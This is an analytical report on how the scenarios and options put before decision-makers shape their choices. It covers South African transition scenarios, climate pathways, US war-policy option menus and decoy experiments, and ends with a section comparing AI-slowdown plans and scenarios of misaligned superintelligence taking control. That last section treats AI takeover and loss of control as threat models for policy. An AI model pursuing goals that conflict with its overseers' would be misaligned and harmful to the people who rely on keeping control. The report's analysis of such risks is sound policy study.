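Tens of thousands of people heard the talk. Sunter also briefed cabinet ministers and, by his own account, discussed the country's future with Nelson Mandela in prison. Admirers credit the two roads with helping white South Africans accept negotiation as the practical choice when many saw it as surrender.

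The pairing tied each answer on whether to negotiate to a single answer on how large a role the state should play in the economy. It omitted a negotiated settlement followed by nationalization or large-scale redistribution, although the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had been committed to nationalizing the mines since the 1950s. It offered listeners who wanted to avoid civil war only a settlement with a small state. Anglo American had an obvious interest in that combination, and its chairman, Gavin Relly, had already led a group of businessmen to meet the exiled ANC in Zambia in 1985. Before the public talks began, the company's leaders already favored the course it went on to promote.

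The talks almost certainly reached influential people, but their effect on events is nearly impossible to isolate. The government that released Mandela in 1990 also faced sanctions, a debt crisis, an uprising in the townships and the end of the Cold War, any of which could have pushed it toward negotiation without a scenario.

The Mont Fleur exercise of 1991 and 1992 had a broader team. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, convened 22 people from the ANC and other parts of the left, business, universities and the white establishment at a conference center near Stellenbosch. German and Swiss organizations paid for it. Adam Kahane, on loan from Shell, ran the workshops and asked participants to talk about what could happen instead of what they wanted to happen. They began with about thirty stories, cut these to nine and finally settled on four, which form a sequence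 of questions:

- **Ostrich.** The government avoids a real settlement, and conflict continues.
- **Lame Duck.** There is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive, so investors hold back.
- **Icarus.** A popular government takes office quickly, spends heavily to meet its promises, enjoys a short boom and then runs into inflation, debt and a collapse.
- **Flight of the Flamingos.** The new government follows sustainable policies, and everyone rises slowly together.

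The team published the stories as a newspaper supplement in 1992, presented them to dozens of political and business groups, and made a video. Icarus was the most pointed of the four, because it warned the ANC about a policy that many ANC supporters expected the party to pursue.

Kahane says in several books that the exercise worked because people from opposing camps built the stories together. Two of the ANC participants later ran economic policy, Trevor Manuel as finance minister and Tito Mboweni as governor of the central bank. Manuel recalled years afterward that he had internalized the scenarios, but said the route from them to government policy was not a straight line. When Mboweni took over the central bank in 1999, he assured an audience that the country was not going to be Icarus. The ANC government had already adopted GEAR in 1996, a program of deficit cuts and market-friendly reform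 that was much closer to the warning in Icarus than to the movement's earlier slogan of growth through redistribution.

Patrick Bond, a political economist, gives a much less flattering account in *Elite Transition* (2000). He treats Mont Fleur as one of a series of scenario exercises, several sponsored by large companies, that drew ANC and union leaders into a consensus acceptable to business. On this view, the participants narrowed the political choice by agreeing, in a pleasant venue, on what was realistic, and the people whom fiscal caution would hurt were not included.

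Part of this criticism concerns motives and is hard to test. Mont Fleur's funders were not South African corporations, le Roux and several participants came from the left, and the Flamingos story included social spending as long as the country could afford it. The part about omission is easier to check, and the critics have a point, since none of the four stories has a government spending heavily and succeeding. That possibility had serious advocates. In 1993 the Macroeconomic Research Group, a team of economists the ANC had encouraged, proposed growth led by public investment, and the ANC leadership set the plan aside.

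Icarus combines a government decision with an uncertainty about the economy. How much to spend belongs on the option menu, while the economy's capacity to absorb the spending belongs in the scenario set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy spending scores 100 if the economy can absorb it and 10 if it cannot, while cautious spending scores 50 either way. If the set contains only an economy that cannot absorb the spending, caution has no regret and heavy spending has a regret of 40. Adding the other scenario raises caution's largest regret to 50 while heavy spending's stays at 40, so minimax regret now favors heavy spending. Different numbers could favor caution. But with Icarus as the only story about heavy spending, nobody had to estimate the payoffs, because there was no scenario in which heavy spending would have done better than caution.

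The evidence of influence is stronger for Mont Fleur than for the High Road, since named decision-makers said they remembered the stories and used their vocabulary in office. But it consists mostly of recollections, many gathered by people connected with the exercise. The ANC's leaders were also hearing about fiscal discipline from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and domestic business, and the rand fell sharply on the currency markets in the months before GEAR. The exercise may have changed minds, or given people who were already changing their minds a memorable way to explain the change.

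### Carbon removal, growth and RCP8.5

Climate scenarios come from a larger and more open community than either of these, and no single client controls them. Research teams find pathways to a given temperature or emissions target using integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, collects the published pathways and summarizes them for governments, but does not commission them. The futures that governments see therefore depend on what a few dozen teams choose to model and what their models can represent.

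Most pathways that limit warming to 2°C or less allow emissions to exceed what the target permits, then remove carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. A common method is to grow crops, burn them for energy and store the carbon underground. In *Duality in climate science* (2015), the energy and climate researcher Kevin Anderson counted 400 pathways in the IPCC's 2014 collection that had at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Of these, 344 assumed large-scale removal. The other 56 needed global emissions to peak around 2010, which had not happened.

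The models use removal largely because of how they count costs. They minimize the cost of reaching a target over the century, and discounting makes an expensive measure in 2080 look cheap today. In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019), Johannes Emmerling and colleagues kept the limit on total emissions fixed and lowered the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent. This reduced the temporary overshoot of that limit from 46 to 16 percent and avoided about 300 billion tonnes of net removal. The discount rate, which strongly affected the regret calculation by DeCanio and colleagues, also helps determine which pathways are available to compare.

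Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016) that relying on carbon removal was an unjust gamble, because a society that delays cutting emissions cannot undo the delay if removal turns out not to work at scale. In a payoff table, delay has a small regret if removal works in every scenario. Adding a scenario in which removal fails could give delay the largest regret of any option.

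The modelers replied that they were answering the question governments had asked. Policymakers had set demanding targets for 2100 while emissions kept rising, and the modelers worked out what would have to be true for the targets to remain achievable. On this view, including removal in a pathway neither recommends it nor predicts that it will succeed. The modelers also widened the set of scenarios. *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target*, published by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues in 2018, did not use crops and carbon storage to remove carbon dioxide. The IPCC included a pathway of this type among its four illustrative pathways that year. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed designing pathways around the peak temperature instead of the temperature in 2100, so that modelers would have to choose the amount of overshoot openly.

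Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The politics of anticipation* (2018) that the earlier pathways helped make large-scale carbon removal a legitimate part of climate policy before anybody had shown it to be feasible. This is a plausible account of how governments came to discuss 1.5°C and 2°C as achievable targets, but it is an interpretation of documents and debates. Construction of removal plants stayed far behind the pathways, so the scenarios seem to have affected what governments promised more than what they built.

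Nearly all the pathways also assume that the world economy keeps growing. In *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (2021), Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen criticized modelers and the IPCC for neglecting futures in which rich countries deliberately produce and consume less. Using a simplified model, they argued that such pathways would depend less on carbon removal and on unprecedented technological change, but they acknowledged that political feasibility was a major problem.

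The omission may have an ideological cause, but it also has a mundane one. Most of the models take economic growth as an input from a shared set of five storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, and average world income rises during the century in all five. One has slow growth, but it results from rivalry and poor education, so the storyline serves as a warning and doesn't test a planned reduction. Modelers have also replied that their tools represent energy systems in detail but represent little of employment, pensions or public consent in a shrinking economy. These are fair reasons to doubt any numbers the models might produce. They don't show that low growth is impossible, though a government reading the collection could easily mistake the gap in the research for evidence that it is.

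**RCP8.5.** In the dispute over very high emissions, critics objected to a scenario that was included rather than to one that was left out. Around 2010 researchers chose four Representative Concentration Pathways as common inputs for climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed it, described it in 2011 as a future with high population, slow technological progress and no climate policy. It was at the high end of the published scenarios without such policy. Climate scientists wanted such a scenario partly because strong heating is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model.

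Many later papers, government assessments and news stories called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the pathway would require a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that presenting it as the expected result of inaction hid the world's actual progress. They thought current policies were more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming than to the nearly 5°C in RCP8.5.

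Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of the pathway, and Schwalm's team considered it a good match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Others pointed out that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could produce high concentrations even if people burned less coal. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a pathway can match past emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100. Hausfather and Peters themselves accepted that researchers could use it to study extreme risks if they labeled it as an extreme case.

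Labeling an extreme scenario as the expected one will mislead readers who weigh futures by likelihood. It does not affect a minimax-regret verdict, which depends on which scenarios are in the set but not on their names or likelihoods. Correcting the label would therefore satisfy Hausfather and Peters without changing the verdict, while removing the scenario could reverse it.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards in federal agencies that cited their reliance on RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order is clear evidence that politicians think the choice of a high scenario matters. It is much weaker evidence of how much the scenario had changed earlier decisions, because agencies usually considered lower pathways too.

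The newest common set, which Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next round of climate models, responds to some of these complaints. Its designers judged that the falling cost of renewables, climate policies and recent trends had made the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 implausible, so the new high case is lower. At the bottom of the range, one scenario limits the overshoot of 1.5°C as far as the designers think possible, and another overshoots further before relying on large net carbon removal. Users can now compare the two approaches directly. The set still excludes planned low growth because it draws on the same family of storylines.

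### What reviews of government scenario planning found

These famous cases may exaggerate the power of scenarios, because few people write about the exercises that governments ignored. In *Scenario planning in public policy* (2009), a review that grew out of work at the European Environment Agency, Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro looked more broadly for evidence of how governments had used scenarios and what had followed.

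Volkery and Ribeiro found that scenarios were mostly used indirectly and early in policymaking. They helped officials recognize an issue, draw attention to it and develop a shared way of discussing it. Governments less often used them to generate specific policies or to test whether existing ones would work in different futures, which is what a regret table is used for. Volkery and Ribeiro attributed much of this to institutions. An exercise was more likely to affect decisions if it had political backing, a connection to the normal policy process and staff to follow it up, but many were isolated projects that ended with a publication.

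Their review also shows that the evidence was thin, since few governments had evaluated their scenario work systematically. Reports of success often came from participants and organizers, as they did in South Africa. The finding about early influence is nevertheless consistent with all three cases. Icarus gave politicians a name for a danger, and the climate pathways made carbon removal an ordinary subject of negotiation, but no ministry in either case published a calculation that turned the scenarios into a decision. Such early influence is hard to audit because the records of the later decision may not show that anyone left a scenario out.

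## How do option menus steer the people who choose from them?

Presidents and ministers seldom calculate regrets. They usually read a briefing paper that describes a few options, then discuss it with the people who wrote it. The choice of options can still influence them, but not through the arithmetic of minimax regret. Government archives and memoirs show how officials drew up some important menus, but they rarely show that a different menu would have changed the decision. Experiments can test that directly, in simpler settings.

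### Kissinger's Option Two

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made the best-known complaint about such menus in his memoirs. In a passage reprinted in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he writes that cabinet departments try to narrow a president's choices. A department forced to offer options will typically put its favorite between "two absurd alternatives" included as straw men, so a totally ignorant leader could satisfy the departments by always picking Option Two of three.

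Kissinger gives no example in the passage, so his claim is an experienced official's generalization and doesn't prove that any particular department did this. He also had a stake in who controlled the options. Before taking office, Nixon approved a plan for Kissinger to define the alternatives himself and control the process from beginning to end, according to The New York Review of Books. The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House* explains that Nixon dreaded receiving a single compromise recommendation that he could only accept or reject. Under the new system, Kissinger's staff screened the agencies' recommendations. This may have given Nixon a wider choice, but it also moved control of the menu from the departments to Kissinger.

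### Options A, B and C for Vietnam

The records of the Johnson administration's review of Vietnam policy in November 1964 are much more detailed. The United States was supporting South Vietnam against communist insurgents backed by the North. After the insurgents attacked an American air base on November 1, a working group from several agencies, chaired by Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy, began studying what to do next.

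In the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, *Military Pressures Against NVN* lists the tasks the group divided among its members. One was to describe the "broad options (3)" available to the United States, so the number of options was apparently fixed before the analysis began. An October paper in Bundy's files, summarized in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, had already listed five options. Two of them combined existing programs with negotiation and added no military pressure. In one, the United States would take the initiative, and in the other it would "wink at" talks among the Vietnamese.

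On November 19, the group's work came before Johnson at the White House. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that the first of three alternatives was a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable. Johnson asked to hear the three again. This time Bundy described them, and that alternative was gone:

- **Option A.** Continue as at present, with reprisals for any further spectacular attacks.
- **Option B.** Attack North Vietnam systematically and with increasing intensity, in a "hard/fast squeeze".
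- **Option C.** Apply a slower, controlled squeeze in order to bring about negotiations.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964), which an aide wrote five days later, records no comment on the difference. It does record a warning from McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, that working-level officials were focusing more and more on Option C and would continue to unless the president objected. He added that nobody had made much progress on a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal. Rusk and William Bundy replied that George Ball, the under secretary of state, had made some progress, though others noted that he had been busy with other assignments. Rusk assured Johnson that no option would gain irresistible momentum.

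Over the month the three options became more alike. Option A gained some low-level pressure on the North, Option B in effect lost its provision for negotiations, and Option C hardened until it resembled the original Option B. By the end of November, every option included military pressure and set terms for talks that the Pentagon Papers call entirely unrealistic. Two fallback positions had also dropped out before anyone developed them. One would have limited the number of Americans in South Vietnam and built a stronger position elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand. The other would have tried a short, conspicuous bombing campaign and sought a compromise if it failed.

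The history concludes that this process precluded "any real Presidential choice among viable options", but that doesn't establish that officials set out to trap the president. Some of the narrowing was deliberate, since the Joint Chiefs' representative objected to including the fallback positions and got the group to play them down. But a presidential directive from March had already committed the government to an independent, noncommunist South Vietnam, and most officials sincerely believed in that goal. The CIA's *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964) found the papers' intelligence judgments generally sound and agreed that the United States needed new courses of action to avoid South Vietnam's eventual collapse.

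Johnson may also have shaped the menu. The Pentagon Papers say that the working group was probably receiving some guidance from the White House, but that it is unclear how much the group's idea of Johnson's views affected its choices. Kissinger thought that, under Kennedy and Johnson, officials' wish to please the president could keep them from setting out real choices. If that happened here, the menu partly reflected Johnson's preferences and was not just a means of changing them.

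The effect on Johnson's decision is also uncertain. His advisers recommended a first phase based on an extended Option A, followed by gradually escalating air strikes. On December 1 he approved the first phase and accepted the second only in principle. When insurgents bombed an officers' billet in Saigon on December 24, he declined to order a reprisal, although the first phase allowed for one. He could evidently refuse his advisers' proposals, but he had no developed case for leaving to compare them with. Ball had written a long memorandum in October questioning the assumptions behind the war, but by his own account it did not reach Johnson until February 1965, when sustained bombing of the North was about to begin.

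In a regret table, omitting withdrawal could have made the other options look safer without changing the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Options A, B and C score 0, 60 and 50 if North Vietnam yields to pressure, and −60, −100 and −70 if it does not. Minimax regret picks C, whose largest regret is 10. If withdrawal is added, with a score of −30 in both scenarios, C still wins, but its largest regret rises to 40. A president who saw only the first table would think that C could never be much worse than the best alternative.

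### Troop numbers for Afghanistan

In the fall of 2009, President Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan, where he had already sent about 21,000 more troops that year. The main accounts of the review are Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), which draws on interviews and meeting notes, and the participants' memoirs. The State Department has not yet published a documentary history of it like the one for 1964.

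General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, offered options for sending about 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 more troops, and recommended 40,000. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower mission aimed mainly at al-Qaeda. At his request, General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked out a plan for about 20,000 troops. Woodward reports that the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, did not want to send this plan to the White House, and that it got there only because Obama insisted.

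At a meeting on November 11, Obama had four options for the number of troops to send: 85,000, 40,000, a variant of 30,000 to 35,000, and 20,000. According to Woodward, he complained that the military had given him only one option. Everyone accepted that the largest force was unavailable, the military leaders had dismissed the smallest, and the other two were versions of the same plan. Mullen answered that they had tried to present a range. On December 1, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing them in July 2011.

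If Woodward's account of Mullen is right, a senior officer tried to keep a serious option off the menu. The account is stronger evidence of intent than anything in Kissinger's passage, though it comes from participants who were on different sides of the argument. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, writes in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that Obama and Biden strongly suspected the military of trying to limit the president's choices, but he did not believe the commanders had a coordinated plan to do so. The commanders may simply have considered 20,000 troops too few for the mission.

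Obama noticed the problem, asked for more options and added a withdrawal date that the commanders had not requested. But he chose a number much closer to 40,000 than to zero. The menu may have drawn him toward it, or Gates, who had proposed roughly that number, may have persuaded him. Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador in Kabul, opposed the reinforcement in two cables that month and asked the White House to study a wider range of alternatives. *The New York Times* later published the cables. As in 1964, every option under serious discussion at the end was an increase.

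The 85,000-troop option is a real example of an unavailable option that could distort a regret table. Nobody could supply that many troops, but the option might have had the highest payoff in a scenario with a strong insurgency, which would have increased the regret of the 20,000-troop plan.

### Steering a vote through its agenda

In one case the intent is certain, because the people responsible published it. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to decide which aircraft to own, by majority vote at a single meeting. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting views. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

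An agenda can influence a vote without adding or removing any option. Suppose nine members are choosing a fleet of planes. Four want only small planes, three want only large ones and two want a mixture. The first two groups both rank the mixture second, and the members who want a mixture prefer an all-large fleet to an all-small one. At each stage, everyone votes for the side that includes their favorite remaining option. If the first question is whether the fleet should be uniform or mixed, "uniform" wins by seven votes to two, and an all-large fleet then beats an all-small one by five to four. If the first question is whether to have any large planes at all, "yes" wins by five to four, and the mixture then beats an all-large fleet by six to three.

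The club used the agenda and chose the fleet the agenda was designed to produce. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recalls that only one member knew the agenda's purpose, and that the fleet was this member's favorite. But he writes that the question of whether the agenda caused the result "can never be answered". The designers knew little about the other members' preferences, and the club might have chosen the same aircraft anyway.

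Plott and Levine then tested the agenda in a laboratory. They paid each volunteer an amount that depended on which option the group chose, and set the payments to create preferences similar to those club members had reported in a questionnaire after the meeting. Each volunteer knew only their own payments. The options were letters of the alphabet, so that feelings about aircraft would not affect the votes, and there were fewer options than at the club. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the original, and where the experimenters altered the preferences, they tried to make it harder for the agenda to steer the group. When they changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the groups' decisions changed.

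This is good evidence that an agenda can determine a group's choice. Applying it to the club also requires assuming that its members had roughly the preferences in the questionnaire and voted as the volunteers did. Applying it to the national-security cases is harder to justify, because presidents don't have to choose by a series of majority votes and can ask for another option, as Obama did.

### Decoys in the laboratory

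Decoy experiments change the menu of options. The best-known kind adds an option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose policy P leads to 4 percent unemployment and 6 percent inflation, while policy Q leads to 7 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation. A third policy with 5 percent unemployment and 7 percent inflation is worse than P on both counts but has lower unemployment than Q. Psychologists call this third policy asymmetrically dominated, and if adding it makes more people choose P, they call the result an attraction effect. In a compromise effect, more people choose P because the added policy makes it the middle option, as a policy with 2 percent unemployment and 10 percent inflation would.

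The political scientist Kaisa Herne tested both kinds of decoy on policy choices in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) and reported that they could shift people's preferences. This experiment is the closest to the subject of this report. Decoy research until then had generally used hypothetical choices, so Herne (1999) repeated the test with gambles for real money and found that the effects persisted. Castillo later replicated the attraction effect with higher stakes and stricter controls, but found it smaller than earlier reports had.

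Two papers published together in 2014 questioned how much this mattered outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) observed that most demonstrations had described every option with a pair of numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. They ran 19 studies, with 68 to 681 people in each, in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. None found an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks. Adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, the opposite of the usual effect, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

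They then kept the options the same and changed only their presentation. In two studies of gambles, participants saw the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In a study of televisions, participants saw picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph.

| Study | Share choosing the favored option, described with numbers | Share choosing it, described visually |
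|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | 14% without the decoy, 28% with it | 24% without, 26% with |
| Gambles, 791 people | 21% without, 37% with | 34% without, 35% with |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33% without, 57% with | 53% without, 35% with |

The fall from 53 to 35 percent in the last row did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study online with 4,033 people. After adjusting for people who seemed to be answering at random, they again found a clear attraction effect with numbers and none with pictures.

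The second paper, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), reached a similar conclusion. It reports 91 attempts to produce the effect with 23 types of product. Only 11 succeeded reliably, fewer than expected for studies of that size. Both pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first reported the attraction effect in 1982, replied that many of these failures were predictable, because the effect should not appear if people already strongly prefer one of the main options or don't notice that the decoy is inferior. In *A zero attraction effect in naturalistic choice* (2021), Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett avoided both problems, using real films as the options, and found an effect of almost exactly zero. But adding an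 inferior plan increased sales in a randomized field experiment, so the effect sometimes occurs in real markets. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (2025), Hasan, Liu and colleagues call such effects both robust and fragile, since researchers have found them in many settings but can also make them vanish or reverse.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a briefing paper. Troop levels and budgets are numbers, like the options in the experiments that found the effect, but most of the paper is verbal description, which weakened the effect in Yang and Lynn's studies. Officials also discuss the options for weeks and often begin with strong preferences, so an inferior copy of an option probably affects them less than it affects volunteers comparing two pairs of numbers. The results are much less informative about leaving an option out,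 which was the main problem in 1964.

### Arithmetic and comparison

The first gamble study shows how a psychological decoy differs from one that works under minimax regret. The safe gamble offered a 73 percent chance of $197, the risky one a 28 percent chance of $516, and the decoy a 23 percent chance of $507. Suppose one spin of a wheel with 100 numbered slots decides all three gambles, and each wins on the lowest numbers.

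| Gamble | Payoff on 1–23 | 24–28 | 29–73 | 74–100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 197 | 197 | 197 | 0 | 319 |
| Risky | 516 | 516 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| Decoy | 507 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 516 |

Minimax regret picks the risky gamble with or without the decoy. The decoy is never better than the risky gamble, so adding it leaves the maximum regrets of the other two options at 319 and 197. But among the people who saw the chances as percentages, adding the decoy doubled the share who chose the risky gamble.

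A decoy option can steer people toward another option by giving them something to compare it with. One explanation is that a bad trade makes a nearby one look good. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000 for each, which may make the second seem a bargain. Another explanation is that a decoy widens the range of values people have in mind, so the favored option's weakness seems smaller. Castillo found that no existing explanation fully accounted for the results, and that one effect of the range worked against the decoy's pull toward the favored option.

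A decoy can change a minimax-regret verdict only if it scores higher than every existing option in at least one scenario, as Global halt does in the invented AI table. A weaker copy of Restrict, scoring 35 if AI is benign and 45 if it is hazardous, would not change any existing option's regret, but it might make Restrict more attractive to a minister reading the table.

An option can look like an inferior copy of another in a summary and still affect the regrets. If each gamble had its own spin, the decoy could win when the other two lost. The risky gamble's largest regret would then rise from 197 to 507, just below the safe gamble's 516, even though the decoy's prize and chance of winning would be unchanged and still lower than the risky gamble's. Likewise, a policy that costs more and is less likely to succeed than its rival may be the best one in some future, so an analyst has to compare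 the two scenario by scenario before dismissing the first as irrelevant.

If Kissinger's absurd alternatives were worse than the department's favorite in every scenario, they could influence a president but not a regret calculation. If they were extreme policies that would do very well in one scenario and disastrously in another, they could also change the calculation. They might then favor the middle option both because it would look like a compromise and because each extreme would have a large regret in the scenario that suited the other.

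## Which futures and plans do supporters of an AI slowdown list?

Supporters of a slowdown have written some of the most detailed accounts of where AI might lead and what governments could do about it, whether to forecast, to persuade or to test a plan. An analyst turning one into a payoff table would need to know which futures it lists, which options it compares, what an opponent would add, and whether the addition would move a minimax-regret verdict toward speed or caution.

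Most of these authors worry above all about misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. They think companies could build it soon and lose control of it.

### AI 2027's two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines AI taking over the work of building better AI during 2027, then splits into two endings. In the race ending, competition between the United States and China continues and AI kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, people slow down at a crucial moment and keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending either course. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular result, and then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

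People choose differently in the two endings, but the technology is dangerous in both. An analyst who turned them into a payoff table would therefore have two options but only one scenario, in which slowing down would have no regret. An opponent of a slowdown would add a scenario in which the racing companies keep control of their AI. Slowing down would then have some regret, and the verdict could move toward racing.

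A forecast can reasonably leave out futures that its authors think less likely. This is a problem only if someone reads the forecast as a list of everything that could happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited alternatives to their own scenario and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones.

### AI 2040 and its plans

In July 2026 the same group, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation titled *AI 2040*. Its six authors write that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that humans will lose control if the race continues. They also fear that, even if the AI stays obedient, a tiny group or one person could end up controlling the world. Their "Plan A" is a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. It also makes AI research public and lets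 dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

They contrast Plan A with four others, labeled B, C, D and S. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement, assuming the United States attempted each from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the main figures as of October. The first two columns of percentages are Lifland's medians, and the last gives the range of estimates from five of the authors. C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

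| Plan | Main idea | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown with public research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's program and spend the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buy time through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
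| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "Other" |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the odds of Plan A or anything like it at 5 to 20 percent.

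The most conspicuous gap is the lack of estimates for Plan S, because the authors are sympathetic to a halt and think it might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect even a well-run halt to collapse into another race within a decade or so, with safety researchers having made less progress because they had only weaker AI to study and to help them. The authors concede that a halt is simpler and so harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. They think the choice depends on how durable a deal would be and how hard it is to achieve *alignment*, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

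Leaving out Plan S, a halt, would be an odd way to steer a regret calculation toward Plan A. If a halt is the best plan when alignment is very hard, adding it would hurt Plan D most, because racing probably already has its largest regret in that future. Plan A could benefit as a middle option, just as adding Global halt to the invented menu helped Restrict. Supporters of a halt have more reason to complain about the omission, since Plan S might have the lowest maximum regret if someone scored it.

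### Why one column of medians cannot yield regrets

Minimax regret requires calculating each plan's regret separately in each future, before combining the results. Lifland's estimates of each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover already combine beliefs about many futures, so the gaps between them are not regrets. Plan A's 72 percent is 22 points above Plan B, 27 above C+, 32 above C and 47 above D. Using those gaps as regrets would treat the column as a single scenario, in which the minimax-regret choice is simply the plan with the highest number.

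Two invented cases for Plans A and C show how much information the column loses. Suppose, for simplicity, that 72 and 40 are averages and that the only uncertainty is whether the international deal holds. Plan C needs no deal, so it would score 40 either way.

| Chance that the deal collapses | Plan A if it holds | Plan A if it collapses | Largest regret of A | Largest regret of C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
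| 20% | 85 | 20 | 20 | 45 | Plan A |
| 4% | 75 | 0 | 40 | 35 | Plan C |

Plan A averages 72 in both cases, but the verdict reverses. Collapse is less likely in the second case but does more damage, and minimax regret depends only on the damage. Lifland's real figures are even harder to break down, because medians do not combine the way averages do.

A collapse of the deal could leave the world worse off than if it had never made one. In *Plan A*, a post on further work by the lead author, Larsen (2026) describes this objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the problem "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the world would keep building computing power while limiting its use for AI research. If the deal broke down, companies could redirect all of that power to a much faster race. The plan's main safeguard is to place each country's new data centers where its rival could seize or threaten them, so that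 breaking the deal would destroy the extra computing power. An opponent would want to include a scenario in which this safeguard fails, which would push the verdict away from Plan A.

The authors' disagreements offer a rough test of the ranking of Plans A and D. According to Hamamoto, their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover run from 70 to 81 percent under Plan A, and from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Plan A leads by at least 15 points whichever estimates are used, so no selection among them could favor racing on this measure. To reverse the ranking, an opponent would have to add a more optimistic estimate from outside the team or count something else, such as the harm from delay.

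### What an opponent would add

The 3 to 15 percent odds are not payoffs, but they suggest a scenario missing from the comparison, in which China refuses the deal. Plan A as defined includes the deal itself, although a president can only propose one and China must accept it. In a payoff table, the option would be "propose a deal", with one column for acceptance and another for refusal.

On Lifland's takeover scale, the possibility that China refuses a deal cannot make minimax regret favor racing over proposing Plan A, though critics of the plan often doubt that China would agree. Suppose racing scores 25 whatever China does, and a successful deal scores 72. If China accepts, racing has a regret of 47. If China refuses, proposing has a regret of at most 25, because the lowest possible score is 0. Refusal could change the verdict only if the payoffs also counted harms such as Chinese dominance,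 which many opponents consider the main risk.

A future in which alignment is easy would probably help them more. Plan A would then have delayed superintelligence by ten years for little benefit. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the plan, replies in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the slow path would still be faster than many enthusiasts expect the fast one to be, with cures for cancer by about 2035 and the economy more than doubling in some years. If so, the regret from waiting would be smaller than it first appears, though not zero. His argument depends on the plan's economic forecasts, which include growth of about 50 percent in 2032. Hamamoto reports that the economic commentator James Pethokoukis regards growth on that scale as close to science fantasy.

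The list of options also has only one really fast plan, Plan D, and it is a weak version of what supporters of speed might want, because it requires as little as 1 percent of resources to go to safety. An opponent of a slowdown would add a fast plan with a much larger safety budget. That plan would do better than D if AI proved dangerous, and if it kept most of the speed, it would still do well if AI proved safe. It could therefore have the lowest maximum regret even when D does not.

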